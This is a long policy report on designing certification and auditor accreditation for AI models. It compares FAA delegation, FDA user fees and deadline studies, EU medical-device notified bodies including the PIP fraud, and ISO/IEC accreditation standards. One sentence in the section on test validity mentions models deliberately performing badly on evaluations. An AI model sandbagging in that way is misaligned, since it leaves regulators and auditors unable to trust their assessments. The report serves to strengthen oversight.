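Neither taxes nor charges are always reliable. In 2011 Congress let the FAA's taxing authority lapse for two weeks, and the agency furloughed nearly 4,000 employees. When the pandemic stopped most flying in 2020, the UK authority lost income from charges and needed government support. An AI authority could bill developers for the hours it spends on each application and pay its permanent staff from a levy or taxes, so that they keep their jobs when applications fall.

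### Whether AI could copy the system

From 2010 to 2018, US airlines made more than 10 million flights a year and had one passenger death in that whole period. The FAA calculated that the death rate per passenger had fallen by 95% over two decades. This record ended in January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people, but a flaw in the airliner's certified design did not cause the accident.

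In January 2020, a committee appointed by the US transport secretary supported keeping delegation, and the practical case for it is strong. Even if Boeing's 1,500 representatives spent only a quarter of their time on FAA work, replacing them would take 375 full-time engineers, about 16 times as many as the FAA's Boeing office had. The FAA would have to hire many of them from Boeing, because few other employers teach people how Boeing's aircraft work.

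The safety record is weaker evidence for delegation than it looks. It covers only US airlines, so it leaves out both MAX crashes, which involved FAA-certified aircraft flown by foreign airlines. Pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also improved, and nobody can tell how much of the gain came from certification. The record does show that flying can be very safe under extensive delegation, at least where other safeguards are strong.

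One of those safeguards is accident investigation. International rules require countries to investigate serious airliner accidents. In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the FAA, does this. Flight recorders preserve much of the evidence. AI has no comparable system. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Without compulsory investigations, an AI authority could delegate a finding to a developer and never learn that the finding was wrong.

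Boeing also produced only twelve derivatives of the 737 in 50 years, so engineers could learn from millions of flights before each new one. AI models change too often for that, and even at Boeing's pace the FAA missed a crucial software change.

The FAA could take work back from Boeing because it had inspectors who knew how to do it. An AI authority with no engineers or computing power of its own would have to accept a developer's findings or stop certifying that developer's models. Outside evaluators already work inside some AI companies, but they don't work under a regulator that could take over their tests. An aviation-style AI regulator should therefore have a funded testing staff before it delegates any work, and that staff should repeat enough of the delegated work to keep its skills.

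## The medicines and medical devices record: fee-funded agencies and private certifiers

Unlike the FAA, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges companies for its reviews, usually more than $4 million for a new drug. Its own staff examine the evidence and make the decision. The European Union relies on private certifiers for medical devices, and manufacturers choose and pay them. A device manufacturer can go to another certifier, but a drug company that wants to sell in the US has no alternative to the FDA.

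### What drug companies pay the FDA

Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) in 1992. According to the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, the Act's user fees paid for more staff to clear a backlog of overdue applications, and in return the FDA agreed to meet performance goals. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists the current fee rates.

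| Fee | Fiscal year 2026 | Fiscal year 2027 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Application with clinical data | $4,682,003 | $4,600,753 |
| Application without clinical data | $2,341,002 | $2,300,376 |
| Annual program fee, per approved product | $442,213 | $416,857 |

Each strength of a drug counts as a separate product, up to five per application. A company with ten eligible products owes about $4.2 million in program fees for 2027. The FDA can waive fees in some cases, such as a small business's first application.

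Application fees supply 20% of the FDA's prescription drug user fee revenue and program fees supply the rest, according to the agency's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024). The program fee works like a levy, which steadies the FDA's income when applications fall. The FDA's *Five-Year Financial Plan* states that the agency pools the fees and must keep a reserve large enough to fund at least ten weeks of operations.

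A company pays the application fee before the FDA decides, and it can resubmit a rejected application without paying again. In the honesty condition, *q* is therefore close to zero for any one application. The program fee also gives the FDA little financial reason to approve more products. The FDA sets its rates to meet a revenue target determined by a statutory formula, so another approved product adds a payer but mostly lowers the fee for everyone else.

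Fees cover roughly 70% of the cost of US drug review, up from about half in 2008, according to ITIF's *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025). The European Medicines Agency (EMA) depends on fees even more. Its *Funding* puts the agency's 2026 budget at €615.5 million, with about 91.5% from fees and charges and 8.2% from the EU. The EMA passes much of its income on to national regulators, whose experts assess medicines on its behalf. These regulators received €234.67 million in 2025, according to the agency's *Key Figures in 2025*. The EMA gives a scientific opinion, but the European Commission grants or refuses the authorisation.

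### A bargain every five years

The fee law expires every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA and the drug industry negotiate the fees and the performance goals, and Congress must then pass a new law. No single company can punish the FDA for refusing to approve its drug, but the industry as a whole bargains over a programme with base revenue of about $1.5 billion a year.

The current programme, PDUFA VII, ends on 30 September 2027. The FDA published its proposed commitments for the next five years in August 2026 and invited comments until 16 October, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* gives 15 January 2027 as the deadline for the health secretary to send the agreement to Congress. If Congress does not act by the end of September 2027, the FDA loses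 its power to collect the fees.

One episode from the negotiations shows the industry's bargaining power. The Trump administration wanted companies to run their first human trials in the US, and the FDA's negotiators proposed a $10 million penalty for companies that ran them abroad. By April 2026 the industry had apparently turned this into a $2 million discount for trials in the US, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). Consumer groups had less influence. The FDA held six consultation meetings with them and other outsiders, but at the sixth, later that month, officials presented an agreement they had already negotiated with industry. The groups raised concerns about transparency and about independent researchers' access to data (FDA, 2026).

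Critics of the fees see the FDA's negotiations with industry as regulatory capture. POGO's *FDA Depends on Industry Funding; Money Comes with Strings Attached* quotes Theresa Mullin, who led the FDA's team in an earlier round of negotiations, as saying that fees should benefit those who pay them "in a way that exceeds the benefit to the general public". Mullin was describing what distinguishes a fee from a tax, and the public also gains when a good drug arrives sooner. But a safety regulator that negotiates its goals with the companies it regulates will find it easier to promise faster reviews than stricter ones.

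### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Under the best-known goal, the FDA promises to decide on 90% of new drug applications within ten months, or six months for "priority" drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments. No law requires it to meet these deadlines, but a poor record could endanger the fees at the next renewal.

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn asked whether the FDA makes worse decisions when a deadline is close. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or received a new "black box" warning, the strongest kind on a US drug label. They found such problems in 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline and 3% of other drugs.

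The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black box warnings, but said that many others were missing from the FDA's own records. The corrected figures were 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs (about 13) and 5% of 226 other drugs (about 11). The dispute over individual warnings mattered because the difference would no longer be statistically significant if four of the 13 did not belong in the count.

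Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, repeated the analysis with a larger sample and found that approvals did bunch before deadlines. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, a jump that did not exist before 1992. Among 337 drugs, approval in the last two months before a deadline roughly tripled the odds of a later black box warning. It also raised the odds of a safety withdrawal about sevenfold, but withdrawals are so rare that the data are consistent with any increase from about 1.5-fold to 32-fold.

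Carpenter and colleagues suspected that the FDA rushed the last stages of drug review. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained that they had too little time to consult outside advisers and finish drug labels. A rushed label can leave out a dangerous dose or interaction even when the decision to approve the drug is right.

Later studies had conflicting results. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) used an internal FDA database of 219 drugs and found no link between the timing of approval and later boxed warnings or safety withdrawals. Two of its five authors had also signed the FDA's 2008 reply. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) covered 222 drugs and biological products approved from 2001 to 2010. Those approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events, a broader measure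 that includes FDA safety communications. On balance, the evidence favours a real effect, but probably a smaller one than the 2008 paper first reported.

Downing and colleagues also found that products reviewed in under 200 days later had safety events at less than half the rate of other products. Quick reviews are therefore not necessarily careless, although the rate may be lower because the easiest applications go through fastest.

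### Fees, deadlines and political pressure

These deadline studies measure what happens when a decision falls close to a time limit. They compare drugs approved under the same fee system, so they cannot show that fees corrupt decisions.

Deadlines can distort decisions even when they were not negotiated with industry. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, examined drug approvals in the US, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. Almost 19% came in December, more than double the share of an average month. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving in the US and before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries, with no rise in either before the other's holiday. In the US and EU, where data on side effects were available, drugs approved just before these informal deadlines had more reported harm. The researchers found no sign that the drugs approved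 in December were harder to review, and concluded that regulators were trying to finish pending work before the deadlines. They could not tell whether patients were worse off overall, because some benefit from earlier access.

More funding speeds up drug reviews. In *Approval Times for New Drugs*, Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that each additional 100 FDA staff shortened reviews by 3.3 months, and that the amount of funding mattered much more than its source.

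Critics also compare drugs approved before and after the 1992 fee law. Wolfe (2014), in *Does $760m a year of industry funding affect the FDA's drug approval process?*, cites a study in which black box warnings and safety withdrawals became more common after the law. This is weak evidence against fees, because the law also introduced deadlines, and regulators have since become better at detecting side effects. The FDA also still turns down many companies that have paid. According to its performance report for 2025, it approved 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard applications filed in fiscal year 2024 in the first round of review.

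Before the fees were introduced, drug companies and patient groups, especially those for people with AIDS, were already campaigning for faster approval, and Congress wanted to satisfy both. The fees have not protected the FDA from politicians since then. In 2025 the Trump administration eliminated 3,500 FDA positions, nearly a fifth of the workforce, according to ITIF.

The capture claim is therefore better supported for the FDA's priorities than for its individual decisions. There is little evidence that fees buy approvals, but the negotiations give industry a regular say in what the agency promises, and the deadlines carried weight because they were negotiated. An AI authority could collect a similar levy without negotiations if the legislature made the levy permanent and set the performance goals itself. Separate talks over fees would be especially risky with only six developers paying,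 because the authority would be bargaining with companies whose models it was about to judge.

An AI authority would still need time limits, since a ten-month review could outlast a model's commercial life. The proposed PDUFA VIII agreement would let the FDA extend a deadline once at its own discretion, which may reduce the pressure to approve a drug in the last week before the deadline. Cohen and colleagues suggest a second review of some drugs approved in busy periods, before the final go-ahead. An AI authority could do the same when several developers submit models at once.

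### How Europe certifies medical devices

Most medical devices in the EU do not need approval from a public agency. Manufacturers can declare for themselves that the simplest products, such as ordinary bandages, meet the rules. For riskier products, they need a certificate from an organisation called a notified body. National authorities designate and supervise these bodies, but the certificates are valid throughout the EU, so a French manufacturer can hire a German or Slovak certifier.

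This arrangement makes it easy to shop for a lenient certifier. In 2012 journalists from the *BMJ* and *The Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a fictitious artificial hip, modelled on one that had already left the market because it released metal into patients' bodies. They found a Slovak notified body that was ready to certify it. An undercover test cannot show how common such certifiers are, but a manufacturer needs only one, because its certificate is valid across the EU.

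### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants in dozens of countries. From 1997 it used TÜV Rheinland, a large German notified body, to assess its quality system. TÜV Rheinland also examined the design file, which specified a medical-grade silicone gel from an approved supplier. PIP instead filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel that it made from industrial silicone.

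TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. Before the auditors arrived, PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone and the records that mentioned it. TÜV Rheinland never had the finished implants tested and never inspected PIP's business records. Comparing gel purchases with implant sales could have exposed the fraud, because PIP bought far too little of the approved gel.

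Surgeons noticed that many of the implants were rupturing. In March 2010 inspectors from the French medicines regulator found the unapproved silicone at the factory and stopped sales. By then about 300,000 women had received PIP implants. A UK government review in 2012 found the implants two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, though it did not find the gel toxic. A French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

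The FDA had inspected PIP in 2000, when the company wanted to sell saline-filled implants in the US. It sent PIP a warning letter that listed at least 11 manufacturing faults. The letter was about different implants and not the silicone fraud, so the FDA might have missed the fraud too. But TÜV Rheinland could have lost a client by criticising PIP, a risk the FDA did not face.

An AI developer could commit a fraud much like PIP's by submitting one version of a model for audit and then serving customers a cheaper version with weaker safeguards. To detect this, auditors could open ordinary customer accounts under other names, send the same questions to the public service and to a stored copy of the certified model, and compare the answers. Even the same model's answers normally vary somewhat, so auditors would need to ask enough questions to distinguish a different model from chance variation.

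### Whether the certifier was liable

Thousands of women sued TÜV Rheinland, partly because PIP was bankrupt. In Germany, Elisabeth Schmitt sought €40,000 and argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP used industrial silicone. Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice of the EU what a notified body had to do.

The EU court ruled in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if a notified body had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all necessary steps to find out. The court also accepted that the certification procedure exists to protect patients, and left the conditions for compensation to national law. Schmitt then lost in Germany, where the judges found that TÜV Rheinland had received no such evidence. In a separate 2020 case,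 the same German court accepted that patients could in principle claim damages from a notified body that broke its duties.

French courts disagreed over whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, and an appeal court reversed that judgment in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned the appeal court's decision in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent. TÜV Rheinland maintained throughout that it was itself a victim of PIP's fraud.

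A penalty imposed more than ten years after a careless audit, and only in some countries, adds little to *L* in the honesty condition. An AI statute could specify exactly which checks an auditor must make and whether injured users may sue an auditor that skips them. This would also protect careful auditors, who could prove they had made every required check.

### Stricter certifiers

EU governments responded before the court cases ended. From 2013, experts from the European Commission and other member states joined the national authority whenever it assessed a notified body. National authorities may be reluctant to close a local business, and the joint teams made leniency easier to spot. The Commission also recommended that notified bodies visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every three years. Some notified bodies lost their designation or gave it up, and their number fell from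 about 80 in 2012 to fewer than 60 in 2017.

The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 turned much of this into binding law. Every existing notified body had to apply for designation again under stricter requirements for staff and independence. Notified bodies must make unannounced visits at least once every five years, which is less often than the Commission had recommended. The same lead auditor should not normally audit a manufacturer for more than three years in a row. For the riskiest devices, auditors must test essential materials and, where appropriate, compare the quantities bought with the number of devices made, a comparison that could have exposed PIP.

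Under the regulation, manufacturers still select and pay their certifiers. It raised *p* and *L* in the honesty condition but left manufacturers free to switch certifiers. Shopping for a certifier became harder mainly because the joint teams removed weak ones and, later, too few were left to choose from.

### The shortage of certifiers

The stricter designation process took much longer than lawmakers had planned. The new rules were due to apply in May 2020, but the first notified body got its designation only in January 2019. The EU postponed the start by a year during the pandemic. By May 2021 there were about 20 notified bodies for medical devices, roughly a third of the number under the old rules. Brexit had removed the British ones, and some others had decided not to reapply. Demand rose at the same time, because the regulation required certificates for many products that had not needed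 them before, including much medical software.

By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission. More than 20,000 certificates under the old rules were due to expire by May 2024. Even if notified bodies had issued all 1,990 since May 2021, replacing the remaining old certificates at that pace would have taken about 13 years. They were speeding up, but not nearly enough to meet the deadline. A certificate commonly took 13 to 18 months.

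Some manufacturers decided that a new certificate was not worth the cost, particularly for products with few buyers. Children's heart specialists warned that they were losing catheters made for infants. A certification rule can therefore harm patients by driving safe products off the market, as well as by letting dangerous ones through.

In March 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines again. Most high-risk devices with old certificates can stay on sale until the end of 2027, and lower-risk ones until the end of 2028, if the manufacturer applied for a new certificate in time and shows that the device poses no unacceptable risk. Lawmakers had little choice by then, since the alternative was to remove thousands of devices from hospitals. But some devices will stay on the market for more than ten years after the 2017 reform without passing its stricter checks.

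The number of notified bodies for medical devices had recovered to about 50 by 2025. That December the Commission proposed a broader reform. It would abolish the five-year limit on certificates and replace full renewals with periodic reviews based on a device's risk. Notified bodies could carry out more audits remotely and would charge small manufacturers less. The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states' governments. The Commission also drafted separate rules setting time limits for each stage of a notified body's assessment. These limits would make waiting times more predictable, but the FDA's experience suggests that certifiers may rush the last stage.

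Certificates without an expiry date would free many auditors to assess new products, but they would suit AI less well than medical devices because AI models change so often. An AI authority could save auditors' time in other ways, such as letting them reuse earlier results for the parts of a system that have not changed.

### Strict designation and enough auditors

An authority that admits only excellent auditors will have few of them at first, and may then have to delay products or waive the audits. Suppose developers release 24 models a year, eight of them dangerous, and the accredited auditors can examine only 15 models and miss 10% of the dangerous ones they examine. If those 15 are typical, five dangerous models get an audit and three do not. If the legislature lets unaudited models go on sale, as the EU did with medical devices, an average of 3.5 dangerous models reach the public. Less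 demanding accreditation might bring in enough auditors to examine all 24. Even if these auditors missed 25% of the dangerous models, an average of only two would reach the public.

The result changes if the law keeps unaudited models off the market. The strict auditors would then let through one dangerous model every two years, but nine models a year, six of them safe, would have to wait. Developers would press for exemptions, and the EU's two postponements suggest that legislators would eventually give in.

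A legislature can reduce this conflict by getting auditors accredited well before audits become compulsory. The EU allowed three years between the regulation's entry into force and its planned start, but had no designated certifier for more than half of that time. Illinois has allowed about 18 months between signing its law and the first required audits. A legislature could also phase in the audit requirement, starting with the most capable models, so that the first auditors work where a missed flaw would do the most harm.

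It could instead delay the start until enough auditors were accredited, but developers would then gain from every month in which auditors failed to qualify. A fixed date is safer if the authority's own staff can do the audits that nobody else is ready to do. Those staff could also take over an auditor's clients, so the authority could withdraw an accreditation without leaving those developers unaudited.

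## Accreditation rules and their use for AI auditors

Accreditors follow much the same procedure whether an applicant tests drinking water or certifies factories. Suppose an invented firm, Tessel, wants accreditation to test models such as Halden 2 for dangerous cyber abilities.

### From application to suspension

Tessel applies for accreditation for a defined scope. For example, it might apply to measure how often a language model completes a fixed set of hacking tasks, and name the methods it will use. "AI safety testing" would be too vague for the accreditor to tell which skills to look for. The accreditor also has to check that its own assessors understand the work Tessel proposes. If they don't, it should hire some who do or turn the application down.

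The assessors then read Tessel's written methods, its evidence that the methods work, its staff's qualifications and its contracts with other clients. A contract to advise Halden on security would be a conflict of interest.

Next the assessors witness an audit, watching Tessel's staff to check whether they follow the written method and admit when the results don't support a conclusion. But Tessel can't carry out mandatory audits until it is accredited, and it can't be accredited until the assessors have watched it do an audit. The authority could help by lending applicants a stored copy of an older model whose weaknesses it already knows.

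The assessors give Tessel a list of shortcomings to correct. People who took no part in the assessment then decide whether to accredit the firm. The accreditor publishes the exact scope of the accreditation, so anyone can see that Tessel may test for hacking ability but may not assess how Halden's board works.

Auditors are still monitored after they are accredited. The international standard for accreditors requires a full reassessment at least every five years and a visit at least every two. Those intervals are long for AI. Leading developers release a model about every two months, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), so one developer could release a dozen between visits. The paper proposes that the overseer examine a mix of randomly chosen audits, high-stakes audits and audits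 that have drawn credible complaints. An auditor that reached an unsupported conclusion would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and serious or repeated failures would stop it from taking new work.

If most of Tessel's hacking specialists leave, the accreditor can suspend that part of Tessel's scope and leave the rest in force. If Tessel doesn't replace them, the accreditor can withdraw the accreditation.

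### The standards, and who checks the accreditor

Five ISO/IEC standards cover most of this work.

| Standard | Who must meet it | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17011 | Accreditors | The body that accredits Tessel |
| 17025 | Testing laboratories | A team that runs a fixed set of hacking tasks on a model |
| 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | A firm that audits a developer's procedures for managing AI |
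| 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | A firm that certifies a hospital's triage assistant |
| 17043 | Providers of proficiency tests | An organisation that sends several laboratories the same model, with known flaws, to compare their results |

A legislature that requires "accredited auditors" should name the standard as well as the scope. A firm accredited under ISO/IEC 17021-1 has shown that it can audit a company's procedures, but this is little evidence that it can break a model's safeguards.

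An EU regulation of 2008 allows each member state at most one national accreditor, such as DAkkS in Germany or COFRAC in France. The accreditor may not make a profit or sell the services that certifiers sell. A certifier must normally apply to the accreditor in its own country, so it can't choose a more lenient one. In the US, several private accreditors compete for the same applicants, which gives each a reason to be lenient.

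Accreditors check one another through peer evaluation. A team from other countries' accreditors examines how a national accreditor works and watches its assessors during real assessments. If the accreditor passes, authorities across the EU must accept its certificates as equivalent to those of their own national accreditors. The evaluators understand the work, but they also know that colleagues from the accreditor they are judging may later judge their own. The reviews that US audit firms gave one another before Enron's collapse had the same weakness. An AI authority could reduce this risk by adding someone from outside accreditation to each team.

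Kalkar and colleagues argue that the body which designates auditors should not evaluate AI systems itself. On this view, an AI authority could have its own testing staff only if a separate organisation handled accreditation. Otherwise, the authority would be judging firms that compete with its own testers.

### OSHA's private laboratories

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to use certified versions of many products, especially electrical equipment. Through its Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory programme, it directly approves private laboratories to test and certify these products.

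A laboratory applies for recognition for specific test standards and sites. OSHA reviews the application, publishes a preliminary finding, invites public comments and publishes its decision. Recognition lasts five years, during which OSHA audits the laboratory. The laboratory must be completely independent of the companies that make or sell the products it tests, and of the employers that have to use them. It must also inspect the factories that make certified products and check for misuse of its mark in the field. The equivalent for an AI auditor would be to keep testing the service that customers receive.

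Since 2000, OSHA has charged the laboratories for processing applications and renewals and for audits. It sets the fees to recover its costs, and Congress lets it spend the money on the programme. A laboratory can't take its application to a rival agency, so paying fees gives it little influence over OSHA. But manufacturers still choose and pay the laboratories.

Full cost recovery would be harder with few auditors. If overseeing AI auditors cost $3 million a year and six firms shared the bill equally, each would pay $500,000, which a small research group could hardly afford. A levy on developers, like the one that funds the PCAOB, would avoid driving such groups out. OSHA's laboratories also test products against detailed published standards that engineers have refined for decades, an advantage an AI authority would lack.

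### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

AI companies can already get certificates from accredited certifiers, but only for some kinds of work. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's procedures for the AI activities within a stated scope, not the safety of its models.

ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets extra requirements for the firms that issue these certificates. Each certificate must state that it does not authorise the company to label its products, processes or services. It must also identify the version of the company's statement of applicability, which lists which controls the company applies. Two certified companies may apply different controls, so a buyer should ask for that document too.

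Conflict-of-interest rules bar a certifier from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security or data protection, or on risk management. It may not carry out their internal audits either, even under another name such as "inspection". It may teach public courses if it uses only generic, publicly available information. It must also have insurance or similar cover, in proportion to its clients' turnover, for losses from breaches of ISO/IEC 42001 duties. This cover is not for harm that an AI product causes.

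Before an audit, the certifier must ask whether the client will withhold any confidential information, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier cannot audit the system properly without that information, the audit cannot go ahead until the client arranges access. This rule is useful for frontier AI, where developers have strong reasons to keep secrets, although the certifier still has to judge how much access is enough.

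The requirements for technical experience are modest. An auditor needs:

- education equivalent to university level;
- four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI;
- 24 hours of training that covers auditing;
- recent experience of at least ten audit days or three management-system audits.

The team as a whole must understand the client's technology and business, so its members can have different specialties. But until the end of 2027, experience of three information-security audits can replace the experience of three AI audits otherwise needed to lead a team. Allowing this is a sensible way to start a new profession when the job is to examine procedures, but experience of information-security audits would be a poor qualification for judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

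Accreditation for this work began before ISO/IEC published its requirements for certifiers. Schellman, accredited by the US accreditor ANAB, certified Anthropic under ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2025, six months before those requirements appeared as ISO/IEC 42006. The iTeh sales page for ISO/IEC 42006 presents BSI, Bureau Veritas and DNV as accredited certifiers, but these are sponsored listings and do not show whether each firm's accreditation covers AI management systems. Buyers should check the accreditor's register before trusting a certifier's claim.

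### The EU's rules for notified bodies

The EU's AI Act gives some auditors, called notified bodies, a role in deciding whether a product may go on sale. A notified body must be independent of the provider whose AI system it assesses, of anyone else with an economic interest in that system, and of the provider's competitors. Its assessors may not take part in designing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. It must always have enough technical, legal and scientific staff who understand the relevant kinds of AI, and it must carry liability insurance unless the state accepts the liability.

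An EU notified body may subcontract work if the provider agrees, but it remains fully responsible and must be able to judge the subcontractor's work. ISO/IEC 42006 forbids a certifier to outsource audits to another organisation, though it can use individual outside experts. The EU's approach is more practical for frontier models, because few firms employ both biologists and cybersecurity experts. Kalkar and colleagues would similarly let specialists work together if one lead organisation remained accountable. However, because the provider can refuse a subcontractor, it has some control over who examines its system. An AI statute could allow refusals only for security reasons or conflicts of interest.

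As with medical devices, the provider chooses and pays the notified body, so the safeguards depend heavily on how these bodies are designated. A national authority assesses the applicant and then notifies the European Commission and the other member states, a procedure that Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification* describes for Germany. The Commission and the other member states have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited, or two months if it relies on other evidence of competence.

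Designation also has a defined scope. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, introduced three sets of codes, one each for biometric systems, the underlying technology, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A body competent to assess medical devices could therefore lack the code for the kind of AI in a particular device. The codes are more precise than a general licence for AI auditing, but they do not provide test methods.

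### Which AI systems need a notified body

The AI Act requires outside assessment by a notified body for only some high-risk AI, although the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, describes notified bodies as compulsory for high-risk AI. Companies can themselves assess most of the uses on the Act's own high-risk list, including systems that rank job applicants. Biometric systems, such as face recognition, need a notified body unless their providers fully apply suitable official standards. For AI in regulated products, the product's own law determines whether outside assessment is needed, and some of those laws also let manufacturers rely on official standards instead.

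Halden 2 would not need a notified body, because the Act regulates general-purpose models separately. The hospital's triage assistant might need one as a medical device. If Halden built its own biometric product on Halden 2, the Commission could be responsible for assessing it. The 2026 amendments require the Commission to assess AI systems that need outside assessment and are supervised by its AI Office, which generally supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model. The EU has partly replaced private certifiers with a public one for the companies closest to the frontier.

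The number of notified bodies designated by late 2026 is uncertain. DATUREX's *Identification numbers and lists of notified bodies* reproduces the Act's requirement that the Commission publish an up-to-date list of these bodies and the activities each may perform. According to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, most member states were behind schedule a week before the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* also reports delays in appointing the authorities that designate certifiers of AI medical devices.

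In July 2026, EU lawmakers postponed the main duties for high-risk AI from that August to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the AI Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They cited delays in preparing standards and establishing national authorities. The postponement gives certifiers time to qualify, but it also delays the income that would pay for their training.

Lawmakers also tried to make designation easier. A certifier can submit a single application under the AI Act and a product law if the product law has a procedure for this. Existing product certifiers may assess high-risk AI under certain conditions for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That permission ends in late January 2028, about six months before the duties for AI in regulated products begin. A medical device certifier that waits until then to apply for designation could lose its power to assess AI just as demand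 rises.

### How many people can do the work

Evidence on the supply of AI auditors comes mostly from interviews and expert opinion. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, reports interviews with 15 people who had experience of AI auditing, model evaluation, standards or training. The interviewees agreed that auditors need technical knowledge, legal knowledge and experience of risk management. They disagreed about how much of each an auditor needs and about who should accredit auditors. Some worried that standards could limit audits to what the standards cover.

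Fifteen interviews suggest that a legislature should not expect the profession to agree on one qualification soon, though they can't show how many auditors exist or how many the new US laws will require. Groves and colleagues recommend certifying individuals through separate tracks, so that someone who audits AI in finance would learn different skills from someone who audits social media.

Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and closely connected to the staff of frontier developers. They warn that people who share professional friends and ideas about risk may overlook the same dangers. An accreditor would probably have to recruit its assessors from the same pool, so they may also miss the dangers that the auditors overlook. It could add experts from fields such as forensic science, who know how to examine a test method even if they have never attacked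 an AI model.

Smith, McKenzie and Jones (2026) surveyed opinions on independent verification for a legislatively ordered study of independent verification organizations (IVOs) in Virginia. Kalkar and colleagues report that respondents rated technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification. Respondents considered IVOs most useful for high-risk AI and where existing oversight was too weak. For catching real harms, they rated a mixture of IVOs and other safeguards at least as highly as IVOs alone. The survey does not show whether enough auditors can provide what respondents want.

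Kalkar and colleagues propose a personal certificate for evaluators, which an IVO's staff would need to keep current. They write that the criteria and institutions needed to accredit or certify AI evaluators don't exist yet. ISO/IEC 42006 already supplies criteria for auditing management systems, but it doesn't cover people who test models. Kalkar and colleagues' own organisations evaluate AI or promote independent evaluation, so they could benefit from a larger profession. A compulsory certificate could exclude talented hackers who never studied for one. An accreditor could let them qualify by finding flaws in a test model.

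### Accreditation without a valid test

An accreditor can confirm that Tessel followed its written method without knowing whether the method measures anything useful. For many AI risks, no test reliably predicts what a model will do after release, so accreditation could make a guess look like a scientific result.

A forensic examiner comparing bite marks could follow every step of the usual procedure and still have no sound basis for naming a suspect. US courts had long admitted bite-mark comparison as evidence, but in a 2016 report, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology found that it was far from meeting scientific standards for validity.

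Accreditation standards address validity. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to validate methods it has developed itself, as extensively as needed for their intended use. But assessors have to decide how much evidence is enough. If the whole field relies on the same weak test, they may accept it because they have seen nothing better.

A narrow scope of accreditation limits the damage. The accreditor could approve Tessel to report how many of 200 fixed hacking tasks a model completes under stated conditions, but not to declare the model "safe from cyber misuse", because a patient attacker might succeed with methods that the tasks leave out. The drawback is that some of the worst dangers would fall outside every accredited scope. For example, auditors may have no valid way to tell whether a model is deliberately performing badly. The authority would still have to decide about such dangers,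 and it should publish its reasons as a judgement, not as a test result.

Validation studies can widen the scope over time. Kalkar and colleagues want research institutes and standards bodies to run these studies and publish the methods so that others can repeat them. Researchers could test a method on models with planted flaws and report its error rate. The 2016 forensic report used earlier studies to give error rates for fingerprint comparison. It concluded that examiners' rate of false matches could be as high as 1 in 306 based on one study and 1 in 18 based on another, so even a method with scientific support can perform very differently across studies.

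That is a reason to test each auditor as well as each method. In a proficiency test, an outside organisation gives the auditor a problem to which the organisation already knows the answer. The test must be large enough to separate good auditors from bad ones. Suppose the task is to find planted flaws, and auditors pass if they find at least 90% of them. With ten flaws, an auditor that typically misses a quarter of them would still pass 24% of the time. With 40 flaws, the same auditor would pass less than 2% of the time, while one that typically misses only one in 20 would pass about 95% of the time. These figures assume that finding one flaw does not make it easier to find another.

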